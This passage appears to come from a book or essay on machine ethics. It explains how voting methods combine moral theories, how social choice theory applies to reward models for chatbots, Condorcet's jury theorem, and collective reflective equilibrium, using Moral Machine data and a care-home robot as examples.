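In their first method, *Nash voting*, a separate learning program represents each theory. Each program has the same budget of votes, which it can use for or against actions, and the designers scale its votes by their confidence in the theory. The programs learned to vote tactically. In a single trolley problem, each cast all its votes for the action its theory rated best, so the theory the designers had more confidence in always won, whether two lives were at stake or many. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, without information about how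 serious the second would be, the programs sometimes saved votes for it, and the number of lives began to affect the outcome.

Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In another problem, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, turn the trolley towards two people or do nothing. The utilitarian program ranked pushing first, and the deontological program ranked doing nothing first. Turning the trolley was a reasonable second choice for both, but the agent almost never chose it.

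The second method, *variance voting*, puts the theories on a common scale. It takes the value a theory gives each action, subtracts the theory's average and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values are spread. The programs cannot vote tactically under this method. The table applies it to one decision, with ten people in the trolley's path and equal confidence in both theories.

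| Action | Utilitarian value | Deontological value | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −0.27 |
| Turn the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 | **0.49** |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.21 |

Variance voting chooses the compromise. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments it also responded to the number of lives at stake.

Its weakness appeared when they gave the agent a "doomsday" option that would harm a huge number of people. Neither theory favoured this option, yet its presence made the agent more likely to do nothing in the ordinary trolley problem. Doomsday is so much worse than any other outcome on the utilitarian scale that the difference between one victim and ten becomes negligible by comparison. With their values and a single decision, the agent needs more than 50% confidence in utilitarianism to choose the utilitarian action without the doomsday option, and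 more than 77% with it.

This defect is hard to remove completely. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, any voting method based on rankings that meets two modest requirements makes one voter a dictator. The first is that the group never chooses an option when everyone prefers another, and the second is that adding a losing option does not change which of the others wins. Variance voting meets the first but fails the second. The doomsday option did not affect Nash voting, but Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting fails the first requirement.

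Both methods start from numbers that the researchers set by hand. For example, they decided that, for a deontologist, pushing a man is four times as bad as turning a trolley towards two people.

### Social choice and language models

The same problems arise when companies train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers usually fit a *reward model*, which gives each response a single score, to choices from many people at once. In 2024, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that when people judge by different standards that are not recorded in the model's data, this procedure in effect applies Borda voting, even if the developers never chose a voting rule.

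Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C. But B wins 70% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so the reward model gives B the higher score. If the developers had not included C, A would have scored higher. The choice of responses to compare can therefore determine whose preferences the chatbot follows.

In a 2024 position paper, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should use *social choice theory*, the study of collective decisions, to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. The same year, Luise Ge and colleagues proved that if a reward model has to score responses by a weighted sum of their features, common ways of fitting it can rank one response above another even when every participant prefers the second. In 2025, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang compared training methods by how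 far they can fall short of the best achievable average benefit to users. In the worst case, a method that uses the same idea of equilibrium as Nash voting did better than standard reward learning.

These results help developers avoid some bad procedures, but they do not show which compromise is fair. Most of them concern general preferences between responses, which include matters of taste as well as ethics.

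### Are large groups more likely to be right?

The best-known reason to think that a combined judgement will be correct, and not just acceptable, is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies when a question has a right answer, each person is more likely than not to find it, and people's errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one person, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

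| Chance that each person is right | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

The bottom row shows the danger of a shared bias. If the bias makes each person more likely to be wrong than right, a large group is almost certain to be wrong. Suppose that people are right 70% of the time on most questions but share a bias on one question in five, where they are right only 40% of the time. The majority of a large group will be right about nearly all the unbiased questions and wrong about nearly all the others, so it will be right about 80% of the time however many more people join.

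The Moral Machine's forty million decisions therefore give a very precise estimate of what its visitors preferred, but a large sample does not correct a prejudice that most visitors share. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which not everyone accepts in ethics.

### Collective reflective equilibrium in practice

Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure that uses public opinion without simply obeying it. They call it *collective reflective equilibrium in practice*, or CREP, and it has four stages:

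1. **Collect** the public's judgements in large surveys and, where possible, in citizens' juries.
2. **Screen** them for framing effects, unrepresentative samples and similar faults. Where possible, researchers also compare what people say with what they do.
3. **Compare** the remaining judgements with the main ethical theories and principles.
4. **Deliberate.** Policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and members of the public work out a policy that fits both as well as possible.

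Unlike ordinary reflective equilibrium, CREP leaves the theories as they are and looks for a defensible policy on one topic. A judgement gains support from each theory that agrees with it, and the deliberators discard any judgement that all or most reasonable theories reject, even if nearly everyone holds it.

Savulescu and colleagues apply contractualism to the Moral Machine. In their version, the right rule is the one people would choose if they did not know which person in the dilemma they would be.

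| Public preference | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Kantian ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare more lives | supports | supports | may require equal chances instead |
| Spare the young | supports | plausibly supports | rejects |
| Spare women | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The preference for sparing women fails when tested against moral theories, although it appeared in nearly all countries. The preference for sparing more lives does well. Age is harder because the theories disagree, and Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling a widespread judgement that some theories support and others reject.

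CREP handles open prejudice better than a vote does, because a preference needs more than popularity to be accepted. But support from several theories is weaker evidence than it looks, because philosophers built those theories partly to fit common intuitions. When a theory agrees with the public, the same intuition may be counted twice. The result also depends on which theories the deliberators include. A panel that added a theory based on respect for elders might reach a different view of age.

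Governments and researchers are taking an interest in the approach. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare it with referendums, which give everyone a direct vote but often produce results too coarse to capture people's reasons. According to a job advertisement that Bauer (2026) posted in June, Savulescu and Sumytra Menon lead a national research programme in Singapore that is named after collective reflective equilibrium and covers artificial intelligence among other subjects.

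### Leaving some conflicts to politics

Cecchini and colleagues leave reasonable conflicts to politics. Similarly, Savulescu and colleagues give public attitudes a much larger role where reasonable people disagree than where ethicists have reached a consensus.

List and Pettit's theorem also applies to politics. They give the example of a party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, they must vote on whether to cut other spending, and a majority may well refuse. Someone must also decide which conflicts are reasonable enough to go to a vote, and that decision can settle the matter before anyone votes. If the nurses' prejudice against religious refusals counted as one side of a reasonable conflict, a majority could impose it on the residents.

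But an elected body, unlike a scoring formula, lets people know who made the decision, demand reasons for it and vote to change it. The care home could let a council of residents, relatives and staff decide how much danger to others justifies overriding a refusal, publish the rule with the council's reasons, and require a new vote every year. The designers would then have to build a robot whose rules the council can read and replace.
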